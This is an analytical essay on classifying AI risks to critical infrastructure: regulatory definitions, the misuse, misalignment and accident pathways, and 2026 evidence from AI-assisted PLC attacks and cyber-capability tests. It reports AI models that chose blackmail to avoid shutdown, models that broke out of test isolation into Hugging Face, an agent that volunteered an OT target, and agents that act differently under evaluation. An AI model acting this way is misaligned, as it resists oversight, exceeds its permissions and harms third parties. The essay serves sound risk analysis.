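The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a "serious incident" almost entirely by its result. The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. It also covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, and must do so within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure in this way. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

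Under this definition, it makes no difference whether a controller opened the breaker because of a wrong map, a falsified sensor reading or an unintended goal. The word "irreversible" is harder to apply. A five-hour blackout may be serious, but the disruption has been reversed, so the incident might qualify only through a death or some other listed harm. A hired attacker's agent would probably fall outside the reporting duty, since nobody sold it as a safety component. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for infrastructure uses to December 2027 at the latest.

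The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to sorting risks by pathway. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of the most capable models, specifies four risks that signatories must assess: cyber offense, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Cyber offense includes large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code names misalignment with human intent or values as one possible source. The Act's duties on these developers began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

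An ordinary error in a power-grid model does not fall under any of the four specified risks. The Commission would learn of it mainly through the code's separate provisions on reporting serious incidents, which again depend on how much harm resulted.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets the highest threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the law does not cover a small controller trained to run one substation, whatever harm it causes.

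The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The first is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or extortion if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

The second of these can cover both misuse and misalignment, because California's lawmakers based it on how closely a person supervises the agent, while the pathways depend on what a person or system was trying to achieve. An attacker who tells an agent to black out a city and then leaves it to work alone could meet the test, and so could an agent that attacks the city's grid for reasons of its own. An attacker who supervises the agent at every step might not meet it, even if the harm and the intention were the same.

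SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident counts even if no one is hurt. A blackout caused by a model that misread a map would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it cost several billion dollars, because it involves none of the three kinds of conduct. This is roughly the reverse of the DHS scheme, which has a category for accidents but none for misalignment.

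### The schemes side by side

The table shows where an event from each pathway would most naturally fit. Attacks on AI systems have their own column because several schemes separate them from misuse.

| Scheme | Misuse | Attack on an AI system | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, 2024 | Attacks using AI | Attacks targeting AI systems | Failures in design and implementation | Failures in design and implementation |
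| Department of Energy, 2024 | Hostile applications | Adversarial attacks; supply-chain compromise | Unintentional failure modes | Unintentional failure modes |
| Principles for AI in OT, 2025 | Not sorted by cause | Not sorted by cause | Not sorted by cause | Not sorted by cause |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Behavior risks, if a user misdirects the agent | Any of the first four groups | Behavior risks, under "goal misalignment" | Mostly behavior, structural and accountability risks |
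| NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 | Excluded | Excluded as a primary cause | Control incident, if the agent breaches a limit | Control incident, if the agent breaches a limit |
| EU AI Act | Probably outside the reporting duty | Serious incident, if the harm qualifies | Serious incident, if the harm qualifies | Serious incident, if the harm qualifies |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offense | Security breach or serious incident | Loss of control | Serious incident, if the harm qualifies |
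| California SB 53 | Cyberattack without meaningful oversight | Theft or alteration of a model that injures someone | Evading control; deceiving the developer | No clear place |

### Filing an unintended goal as a design failure

Suppose a utility finds that its AI controller has been disconnecting customers to relieve overloaded lines and recording the cuts as automatic relay trips. An official using the DHS categories could file this only under failures in design and implementation. That label is defensible, and it keeps responsibility with the people who built and installed the controller.

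How an AI risk is classified affects how people respond to it. The sector agencies' suggested remedies for AI risks included validating data and models, having humans oversee automated processes, and setting policies on how staff may use AI. Validation normally assumes that a system behaves in service much as it did in testing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may change their behavior during evaluations, so a clean test result is weaker evidence for such an agent than for a faulty forecasting tool. Human oversight is also less effective if the overseers rely on records that an AI controller has falsified. The remedies are still sensible, but someone who expects a defect may apply them in a way that such a controller could defeat.

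How cases are filed also affects statistics. If a regulator receives 40 reports of design failures one year and 30 the next, the drop could mean that utilities have corrected their maps and sensors. It could also hide a rise in cases of unintended goals from one to eight, which the regulator would badly want to know about if utilities were about to give their agents more authority.

Who should act also depends on what went wrong. A utility can correct its own map, but it usually can't retrain a vendor's model. The November 2024 framework made developers responsible for aligning models, so if a report says only "design failure", the one company that can change the controller's objective may not learn that the objective is wrong.

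Operators can reasonably object that risk categories are of little use to them if they can't apply them during an incident. A small water utility has no staff who can determine what an AI model is pursuing, but it can still cut the model's access, switch to manual control and restore service. The allied agencies make a similar point about security in general. They advise organizations to handle AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks because, they say, the distinction between AI and other security risks is increasingly disappearing. DHS likewise noted that some mitigations address several risks at once.

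The reply is convincing for the first hours of an emergency, when the same few actions are right in almost every case. It is weaker for earlier and later decisions, such as what to demand from a vendor, what to test and what to tell a regulator. Even for those, an operator doesn't have to determine the model's goals, because the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA depends on whether anyone instructed the action and whether it breached a limit. Staff can often begin to answer both questions from logs and permissions. A utility could keep the DHS category and add the two questions to its incident form.

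## The argument for separating the pathways

Adding two questions to an incident form costs a utility almost nothing. Asking everyone who warns about AI and infrastructure to name a pathway is more demanding, so it needs an argument. The argument has four premises:

1. Misuse, misalignment and accidents have different causes.
2. Evidence for one pathway is often weak evidence for another.
3. The pathways respond to different safeguards.
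4. Analysts have to estimate their probabilities in different ways.

If these premises are true, nobody can fully assess a claim that AI threatens infrastructure unless the claim names a pathway. An engineer who doesn't know what would cause a blackout can still calculate how long a hospital's generators would last, but she can't tell which findings would support the claim, which safeguard to buy or how often to expect such a blackout.

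### Causes, safeguards and estimates

Researchers were classifying AI dangers by cause before today's chatbots existed. Slattery and colleagues built their causal categories on a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy, which separates dangers that come from outside an AI system (on purpose, by mistake or from the environment) from those that arise independently within it. These categories roughly match misuse, accidents and misalignment. Shah and colleagues likewise trace misuse and misalignment to different adversaries, and mistakes to the complexity of the real world.

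Other researchers categorize the risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys schemes including one based on misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another with six types based on accountability. The argument doesn't depend on having exactly three pathways, only on their causes differing enough to change what an investigator would look for.

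Different causes tend to call for different safeguards. A strong password on a PLC keeps out an intruder but does nothing about the utility's own AI controller, which already has permission to send commands. Retraining the controller to pursue a better objective would not slow the intruder. Some safeguards work against several pathways, and *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that familiar security controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents. So the premise is about the full set of safeguards a utility needs, with exceptions for some individual safeguards.

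Methods of estimation differ because the available records differ. Past forecasting errors are a fair guide to future ones, but past attacks are a weaker guide, because attackers change their methods when defenses improve. For misalignment in agents that utilities have not yet deployed, there is no operating record at all, so analysts often break the risk into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out such a chain: some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power to achieve them, and this disempowers humanity. An analyst would estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiply:

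P(all four) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(seeks power, if both) × P(disempowerment, if all three)

That chain leads to an existential catastrophe, which is far worse than a blackout. A controller that cuts off customers to meet a badly chosen target could black out a district without seeking power, so a grid planner would need a shorter chain with different numbers. Neither chain would help estimate how often criminals will attack.

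### What an attack script is evidence of

A likelihood ratio makes the premise about evidence more precise. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying it by the odds someone gave an explanation beforehand gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose security staff at a utility find an AI-written attack script on an engineer's computer. Before finding it, they put the odds that an attacker was using AI against them at 1 to 50, or about 2 percent. They think they had a 30 percent chance of finding a script like this if there is such an attacker, and a 0.3 percent chance if there isn't, since an authorized tester might have left it there. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 0.3, or 100. Multiplying the original odds by 100 gives 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

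The staff might also wonder whether the utility's own AI agents have an unintended goal. Suppose the prior odds of that were also 1 to 50. A script like this is about as likely to turn up whether or not the agents have such a goal. If the chance is 0.9 percent either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the script should not change the staff's opinion. Perhaps a misaligned agent would occasionally write such a script itself, which might raise the chance of finding one to 1 percent if the agents were misaligned. The ratio would then be about 1.1, and the probability of an unintended goal would rise from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

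These numbers are invented, and further details could change them greatly. If logs showed that the utility's own agent wrote the script without being asked, the script would become strong evidence about the agent and much weaker evidence of an attacker.

Evidence about agents can be just as uninformative about attackers. The CyberWire reported on cybersecurity tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and deliberately disabled some safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took actions that nobody had authorized, such as creating fake online identities. That finding is meaningful evidence of how agents behave under those conditions, but it is of almost no use for estimating how many criminals want to attack a water utility.

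Evidence of capability, however, bears on more than one pathway. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a utility's network, both a successful criminal attack and a damaging intrusion by a misaligned agent become more likely, since each requires that skill. The result doesn't show that any human or AI will use the skill against a real utility. Because the pathways share some evidence, the premise is only that evidence for one is *often* weak evidence for another.

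### Four claims from 2026

Comparing a headline with its article, and the article with its source, can reveal where a claim goes beyond its evidence. Three errors are especially common. A writer may treat a system's capability as evidence of intent, a test result as a real-world event, or a recoverable outage as a sign of catastrophe.

On August 25, Axios published Sabin (2026), *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, under the headline "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities". In the text, Sabin wrote that AI "isn't fundamentally changing how hackers break into these systems" but reduces the time and expertise they need. She also noted that recent attacks on water systems and a British power plant seemed to have caused only limited disruption.

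Her main source on AI was *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA had published the previous week. The agencies reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against PLCs in the United States for reconnaissance and to develop their capabilities. They judged that the attackers were "likely" preparing to disrupt operations, but did not report that the scripts had disrupted anything. The link between AI and the disrupted water systems was that the scripts were used against the same kind of device that attackers had targeted in the water systems. TechCentral.ie reported that it was not clear whether the same groups were responsible for both.

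The headline is not false, and it identifies the right pathway. Unauthorized access to a PLC is already a hack, and the agencies did say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise attackers need. But a reader could easily conclude that AI had helped to cause the loss of water pressure in several towns. That would be a test-to-field error, though an unusual one, because the attackers were testing their tools on real equipment. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* went further, with a headline about hackers hitting US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", a comparison the agencies did not make.

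The Register's *Black Hat and DEF CON are AI conferences now, too* reports that AI and its effects on infrastructure dominated conversation at the two security conferences, held in Las Vegas in August. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS collected the warnings in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), whose headline describes autonomous AI attacks nearing the "red line" of "kinetic disaster", meaning physical destruction. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI predicted that weaponized AI would disable the safety systems of critical infrastructure and cause such a disaster.

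The article's strongest evidence about AI was a July campaign in which attackers used AI agents to steal data and credentials from government bodies and at least seven energy companies. The article also described the attacks on small-town water systems, but added that there was no evidence they had involved AI. Data theft and brief water problems are serious, but neither shows that an attacker can defeat independent interlocks and cause mass harm. The error is to infer catastrophe from outages. The article also stated no threshold for "disaster", so no one could check the prediction later.

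Even a large physical attack can be far from catastrophic. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes an attack on a substation near Cologne that knocked out 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity while the wider electricity supply remained stable. This shows that the amount of lost generation alone is a poor measure of harm, though it doesn't show that every grid would cope.

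Some of the conference evidence also came from the wrong pathway. In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Mastercard (2026) reported that OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton described this incident at Black Hat and said that "fully automated offensive attacks are real now". The incident supports the claim that models have the skill to carry out such attacks, but it is weak evidence about what criminals are doing because no attacker had directed the models at Hugging Face. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) summarized a Black Hat panel where a CISA official described Iran-linked malware that altered a PLC's safe operating limits. That is much more direct evidence of physical danger, but the summary does not mention AI.

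**Hacking and blackmail.** In November, the headline of YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) combined autonomous hacking with the news that leading models "choose blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down". The two halves rely on unrelated evidence. The first is about a criminal tool, found by Google, that turned security patches into working attacks without supervision. A person built it and chose its targets, mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. The second is about experiments in which Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated scenarios, some involving a threat of shutdown. Anthropic emphasized that it had limited the models' choices, according to Fortune (2025). Kahn (2026) reported follow-up experiments in which models schemed to keep other models from being shut down.

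Together, the two halves suggest an AI that hacks because it wants to survive. This confuses capability with intention, because the tool could work without supervision but its purpose came from its operator. Readers also confuse test results with behavior in the field if they conclude that models blackmail people in ordinary use. The experiments are evidence for misalignment, but finding the criminal tool does not strengthen that evidence.

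The summary under the headline makes the opposite mistake by tracing every documented intrusion to a human who "built, paid for and aimed the system". That fits the criminal cases, but OpenAI had not aimed its models at Hugging Face. A reader who relied on the summary would miss one of the year's most important pieces of evidence about misalignment.

Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (October 2026) covered research by the security company Frenos, which gave 10 unnamed models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced a complete plan in about 90 percent of attempts. By describing this as hacking, the headline wrongly extends a test result to the field. The models wrote plans but did not have to carry them out against a working plant with interlocks and operators.

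The phrase "getting better" also implies a trend, but the article's figures come from a single study. Sabin credited "the world's most advanced AI models" with alarming success rates, but three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent of attempts. However, a co-founder of Frenos said that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have raised the scores, so the study may understate what the models can do.

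More careful wording can be just as short. Jones (2026) included "in tests" in the headline *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Machine's headline used two short sentences to separate the actions of AI agents from those of human saboteurs. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* names misuse in its title and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

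### When two pathways meet

The premise that the pathways have different causes would be doubtful if most real events had several causes that nobody could separate. Grey and Segerie concede that many AI risks combine pathways or resist clear categorization. The reply is that investigators can describe a mixed case by its components, asking for each one who or what acted, with what aim, and whether the harm would have happened without that component.

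In an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, for example, a human attacker used Anthropic's model Claude to explore the office network. Claw Times, citing the security company Dragos, reported that Claude identified a server that led toward operational technology (OT) and recommended it as a priority target, without being asked to look for industrial systems. The attempt to get into that server failed, although Small Wars Journal called the event a "strike" in its headline, *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026).

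The available evidence supports treating the case as misuse of a capable agent, without a separate unintended goal. Claude's initiative makes it look partly like misalignment, and Fortuna (2026) even grouped it with the Hugging Face incident as a sign that AI was no longer waiting for permission. But the intrusion would not have happened without the attacker, and Claude was serving the attacker's goal in a way the attacker would presumably have welcomed. Claude's suggestion is an example of uplift, the extra success that AI gives an attacker, because the attacker might never have noticed the server without it. Anthropic did not intend any of this, but that is true of most misuse.

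The Hugging Face incident is a better example of a mixed case. Furze (2026) explained in *Rogue AI* that OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the test and was relying on an isolated environment to contain the models. The isolation failed, and the models broke into another company's systems. Fortuna emphasized the models' pursuit of a better test score, while Fowler (2026) compared the incident in *Fragments* to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed weak controls. Furze argued that none of the summer's incidents involved a "rogue AI".

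These writers disagree less than their labels suggest. The harm to Hugging Face required both weak isolation and models looking for a forbidden shortcut. The incident therefore combined misalignment, in how the models pursued their goal, with an accident caused by bad deployment. Engineers can strengthen the isolation and developers can train the models differently, and neither fix requires the other.

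The pathways can be harder to separate when one exploits another. Former CISA director Jen Easterly predicted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers would manipulate the data and incentives of autonomous systems so that an AI "acting exactly as designed" would take harmful actions. If attackers did this by exploiting a badly chosen objective, risk analysts could not treat the attack and the misalignment as independent.

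Suppose a utility has a 2 percent chance of a serious attack this year, and one AI controller in ten has an objective that an attacker could exploit. If attackers choose targets without regard to the controller, the chance that the utility is attacked and has such a controller is 2 percent times 10 percent, or 0.2 percent. But attackers may look for vulnerable controllers. If half of the utilities they attack have one, the chance is 2 percent times 50 percent, or 1 percent, five times as high. An analysis that separates a mixed case into components therefore has to include how one component affects the others.

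### Growing capability and access

Another objection is that although the pathways have different causes, what they share matters more. As AI systems become more capable and gain access to more equipment, misuse, misalignment and accidents might all become more likely. Ivezic (2026) writes in *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power* that alignment determines whether an AI wants to cause harm and security determines whether it can. Weak security would also help a human intruder.

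The same AI skill can also cause harm through different pathways. In *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the biggest threat from AI systems that exploit loopholes may come from machines doing exactly what people ask. An attacker could use an AI's skill at finding loopholes to find a flaw in a utility's network, while a controller could use the same skill to meet a badly written target without giving customers the reliable power the target was supposed to protect.

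Growing reliance on AI could also make all of these events more damaging. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually displace human workers in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. If no one in a town can still run its pumps by hand, a water outage will last longer whether the controller was hacked, misaligned or faulty. *Load-Bearing* compares this shift with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to manage.

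So a regulator with little time might reasonably watch capability and access first, though neither affects every pathway equally. A more capable model may read network maps more accurately, which would make accidents less likely, but it may also be more useful to an attacker. The effects of access vary even more. Most of the water systems attacked in the summer of 2026 were small ones whose PLCs were exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords, according to CBINEWS. A utility like that could refuse to use any AI and still be attacked with someone else's. Giving an AI agent control of the pumps, by contrast, creates new opportunities for accidents and misalignment.

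Shared causes are still a good reason to revise estimates together. If a new model is much better at operating industrial software than experts expected, a utility that plans to give it control of pumps should review its estimates for attacks, unintended goals and ordinary errors together. The estimate for attacks may go up while the estimate for ordinary errors may go down, and a single figure for "AI risk" would hide both changes.

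## Misuse: attackers who use AI against infrastructure

In misuse, a person with a harmful aim uses AI for some of the skill or labor needed to achieve it. By August 2026, attackers were using AI against industrial controllers in the United States, and several laboratories have had AI models attack test equipment. The added danger depends on how much work it takes to cause a physical effect and how much of that work AI can do.

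### From an aim to a physical effect

Suppose an extortionist wants to cut off a town's water. He has to pick a utility and learn what equipment it has. He then needs a way into its computers, and usually a route from the office network to the control system. He also has to work out which controller runs the pumps, what its readings mean and which commands it will accept. Even then, an interlock may block the commands, or a worker may switch the pumps to manual and restore the supply the same afternoon.

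Attackers can skip several of these stages if a utility has connected a PLC directly to the internet and never changed the default password. They don't need to go through its office network first.

| Stage | What AI can save | What can still stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying a target | Time spent reading manuals and public records | Very little, if the information is public |
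| Getting in | Time and skill in finding known weaknesses and writing scripts | Patched, well-protected systems |
| Reaching the control system | Expertise in recognizing which machines matter | Separation between the office network and OT |
| Understanding the process | Expertise in unfamiliar equipment | Local details that nobody has written down |
| Preparing commands | Time and skill in writing and adapting code | Lack of matching equipment to test on |
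| Causing lasting harm | Not much, on the evidence so far | Interlocks, manual control and repair crews |

AI most clearly saves attackers effort when the work consists of reading documents or writing code. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin in August that attackers might once have had to obtain a device, or study its technical manuals closely, before they could target it.

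Attackers may be held back more by a lack of expertise than by a lack of time. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attacks on industrial plants have been rare because few attackers have the industrial know-how, and that AI can now supply some of it. In an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, for example, Claude identified a server that led toward operational technology. The article concludes that the attack was worthless but that identifying the server was not, because the developers of ZionSiphon, an earlier piece of malware, could not do the same. This is a fair point, but it concerns only one stage of an attack. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the server, so we can't tell from this case whether Claude could have explained how the pumps worked, let alone stopped them.

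### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. For a given task and a given group of attackers, one way to express it is:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

To properly measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers would recruit people of similar skill, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI model, and have everyone attempt the same attack on a replica of a plant. The other half would keep their search engines, manuals and existing hacking tools, because real attackers already have those and comparing AI with no help at all would exaggerate its effect.

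The result also depends on who the attackers are. In an invented example, 4 of 40 novices succeed without AI and 14 of another 40 succeed with it, so their success rate rises from 10 to 35 percent, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If 30 of 40 specialists succeed without AI and 32 of 40 with it, the uplift is only 5 points. The novice result would matter to a utility that mostly faces amateurs, and the specialist result to one that expects a hostile state's best team.

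AI can also make a group faster without making it more skilled. If AI cuts the time a team needs to prepare an attack from 20 days to 4, the team's success rate may not change, but it can attack five times as many utilities in the same period.

Most published tests measure how far a model gets with little or no human help. A model that completes an attack alone may let an untrained person do the same, if that person can access the model and its safeguards don't prevent it. Such a test is much weaker evidence of how much the model would add to what a specialist can already do.

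### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

The official evidence that attackers are using AI against PLCs comes mainly from an advisory that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued on August 19, 2026. The agencies observed attackers searching the internet for Siemens PLCs with outdated software or weak protection. The attackers used AI to write scripts based on public information and disguised them as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies reported that the attackers both read data from PLCs and wrote data to them. The most heavily targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities.

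The targeted models include PLCs designed for safety functions. This is worrying because an interlock may depend on such a device, but the agencies did not report that anyone had defeated an interlock.

The agencies inferred that the attackers were "likely" preparing for disruption. Reading and writing data would fit that aim but would also fit a group that was only practicing, and the agencies listed reconnaissance and capability testing among the potential purposes.

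They did not name the attackers or any victim, give the number of PLCs involved, describe a physical effect, or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They stated that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but gave no before-and-after figures, so this is a judgment about uplift rather than a measurement. They also warned of a "high-probability attack scenario" for poorly protected PLCs without stating a probability, a time frame or a level of harm.

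An advisory has to warn people quickly, and publishing more detail could expose victims or sources, but readers cannot tell from this one how much difference AI made. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses in exposed devices, which a competent person could have done without AI.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes a more alarming reading from Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, which tests the security of industrial systems. Proctor called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and added that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. That may be true of a small pumping station where the PLC is the only safeguard, but at a chemical plant with a separate safety system, the second half includes the hardest stage of the operation.

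### The water attacks and the British power plant

The advisory came out during a wave of attacks that did have physical effects. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions aimed at PLCs, according to Greig. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. A drop in pressure can let contaminants into the pipes, so these notices do not mean that anyone poisoned the supply.

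Less is known about the British case. Sabin relayed a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant around the time the US attacks began, prompting a four-day shutdown. The newspaper also reported that the intrusion did not affect the country's wider power supply. As of late August, the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were not public. The word "prompting" also leaves open whether the hackers shut down the plant or its operators did so as a precaution. Only a shutdown by the hackers would show that they could control the equipment.

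Sources differ in how firmly they attribute the attacks to Iran. In July, federal agencies said that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting PLCs from several manufacturers. Greig described Iranian involvement in the water intrusions as alleged. By October, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) attributed the attacks to Iranian hackers without qualification in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, a policy opinion article that presented no new forensic evidence. Mueller told Sabin that he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the US and British attacks.

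| Events | Known effects | Attribution | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens PLC campaign | None reported | None in the advisory | Reported by five US agencies |
| US water attacks | Pressure changes and boil-water notices in some towns | Iranian hackers, with varying confidence | Not established |
| UK power plant | Four-day shutdown, no wider loss of supply | Iran-backed hackers, according to the Telegraph | Not established |

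The "reported" in the table's first row does not apply to the other two rows, even though all three cases came to light in the same summer and the water attackers also targeted PLCs. The water attacks did not need AI to succeed. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky write that about 80 percent of US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene and that the summer's attackers exploited this. They say advanced AI makes this weakness more dangerous, but they do not describe it as the tool the attackers used.

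Investigators may also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. A programmable logic controller (PLC) receives the same command whether a person or a model wrote the script. If investigators recover the code, they can look for signs that a model wrote it. Analysts did this with malware from the group GOFFEE, which Help Net Security describes as having characteristics typical of LLM output. An AI company can also search its own records. A small utility that finds its pump settings changed has neither the code nor those records.

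The lack of evidence of AI in the water attacks should only somewhat lower a reader's confidence that the attackers used it. Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that the attackers had or hadn't used AI, and that investigators had a 50 percent chance of detecting and disclosing any AI use. The investigators' silence would then be half as likely if the attackers used AI as if they didn't, so the probability of AI use would fall from 50 to about 33 percent.

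CISA's November 30 alert about attackers' AI agents is a reason to expect that future attacks will use AI, but it doesn't by itself establish what happened in the summer.

### The Frenos planning tests

In a test, researchers can see everything the AI does, whereas the field reports describe attackers whose methods are only partly visible. Proctor's company, Frenos, ran one of the largest such tests for OT. Sabin reported in October that it tested 10 models nearly 17,000 times, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

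The success rates varied enormously:

| Models | Successful attempts at a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Luck can't explain gaps this wide between models over so many attempts. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or find out why some did so much better. A low score might mean that a model was poor at planning or that it refused to help.

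The result for the foreign open-weight model may be the most useful to a utility. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no company can watch for misuse or close the attacker's account. Criminals may get more help from a model that succeeds a third of the time without supervision than from a better one whose developer blocks them.

Frenos sells security testing, so it benefits if utilities take the results seriously. That is a reason to want the model names, the scoring rules and a replication by someone with no financial interest in the results, though it doesn't suggest that the numbers are wrong. As a specialist company, Frenos is well placed to judge an industrial attack plan.

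Even a perfect plan is not a physical effect. Suppose that after making a workable plan, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting into the control system, then a 40 percent chance of getting the equipment to obey, and finally a 10 percent chance of causing harm that lasts beyond a day. With a model that plans successfully 90 percent of the time, the chance of lasting harm is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent

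If the model succeeds 20 percent of the time, the chance of lasting harm is 0.4 percent. The numbers after the first are invented to illustrate that better planning can make lasting harm four and a half times as likely while most attempts still don't cause it.

Even failed attacks can do damage. Sabin noted that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so a clumsy attack might interrupt a service without the attacker ever gaining control of it.

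### Tests on real devices

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an experiment on real equipment by the security company Forescout. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an attack that worked on one model of PLC to another model from the same manufacturer. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and it ended with the device permanently disabled.

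Whether that was a success depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wanted quiet control of a pump would have lost both the control and the element of surprise, but someone who only wanted to cause trouble might be satisfied with a dead controller that the utility has to replace. A claim of uplift also requires comparing the hours and hundreds of dollars this took with what a specialist would need for the same job.

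On the same day, Jones covered a report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking PLCs used by water utilities. The two articles probably describe the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested later steps in the attack chain. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. The models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from a compromised device at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

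This is stronger evidence than a written plan because equipment in the laboratory physically moved. It shows that unfamiliar equipment does not reliably stop current models. But the 16-minute run began after the first barrier had already been breached. The test also doesn't show that such an attack would harm a community, because the laboratory had no customers who could lose service and no workers who could drive out to reopen a closed valve. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so, as with Frenos, an independent repeat would be useful.

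### Government tests in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has less of a commercial interest, and it has tested successive models on the same simulated industrial attack, called Cooling Tower. The attack has seven steps that lead through an office network to an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that both models got stuck on the office steps, before reaching the control system.

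The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Going from no successes to some still matters, because an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success and failures had no consequences, five attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

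In a defended network, failed attacks have consequences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study of AI attacks on realistic company networks, found that models completed a meaningful share of the tasks but behaved inconsistently from one run to the next. The models also fell for decoys set up to catch intruders and left warning signs that a defender could act on. After the first alarm, the defender might disconnect the network before the attacker could try again.

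Models have improved a lot since June. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulation, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's previous simulations, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

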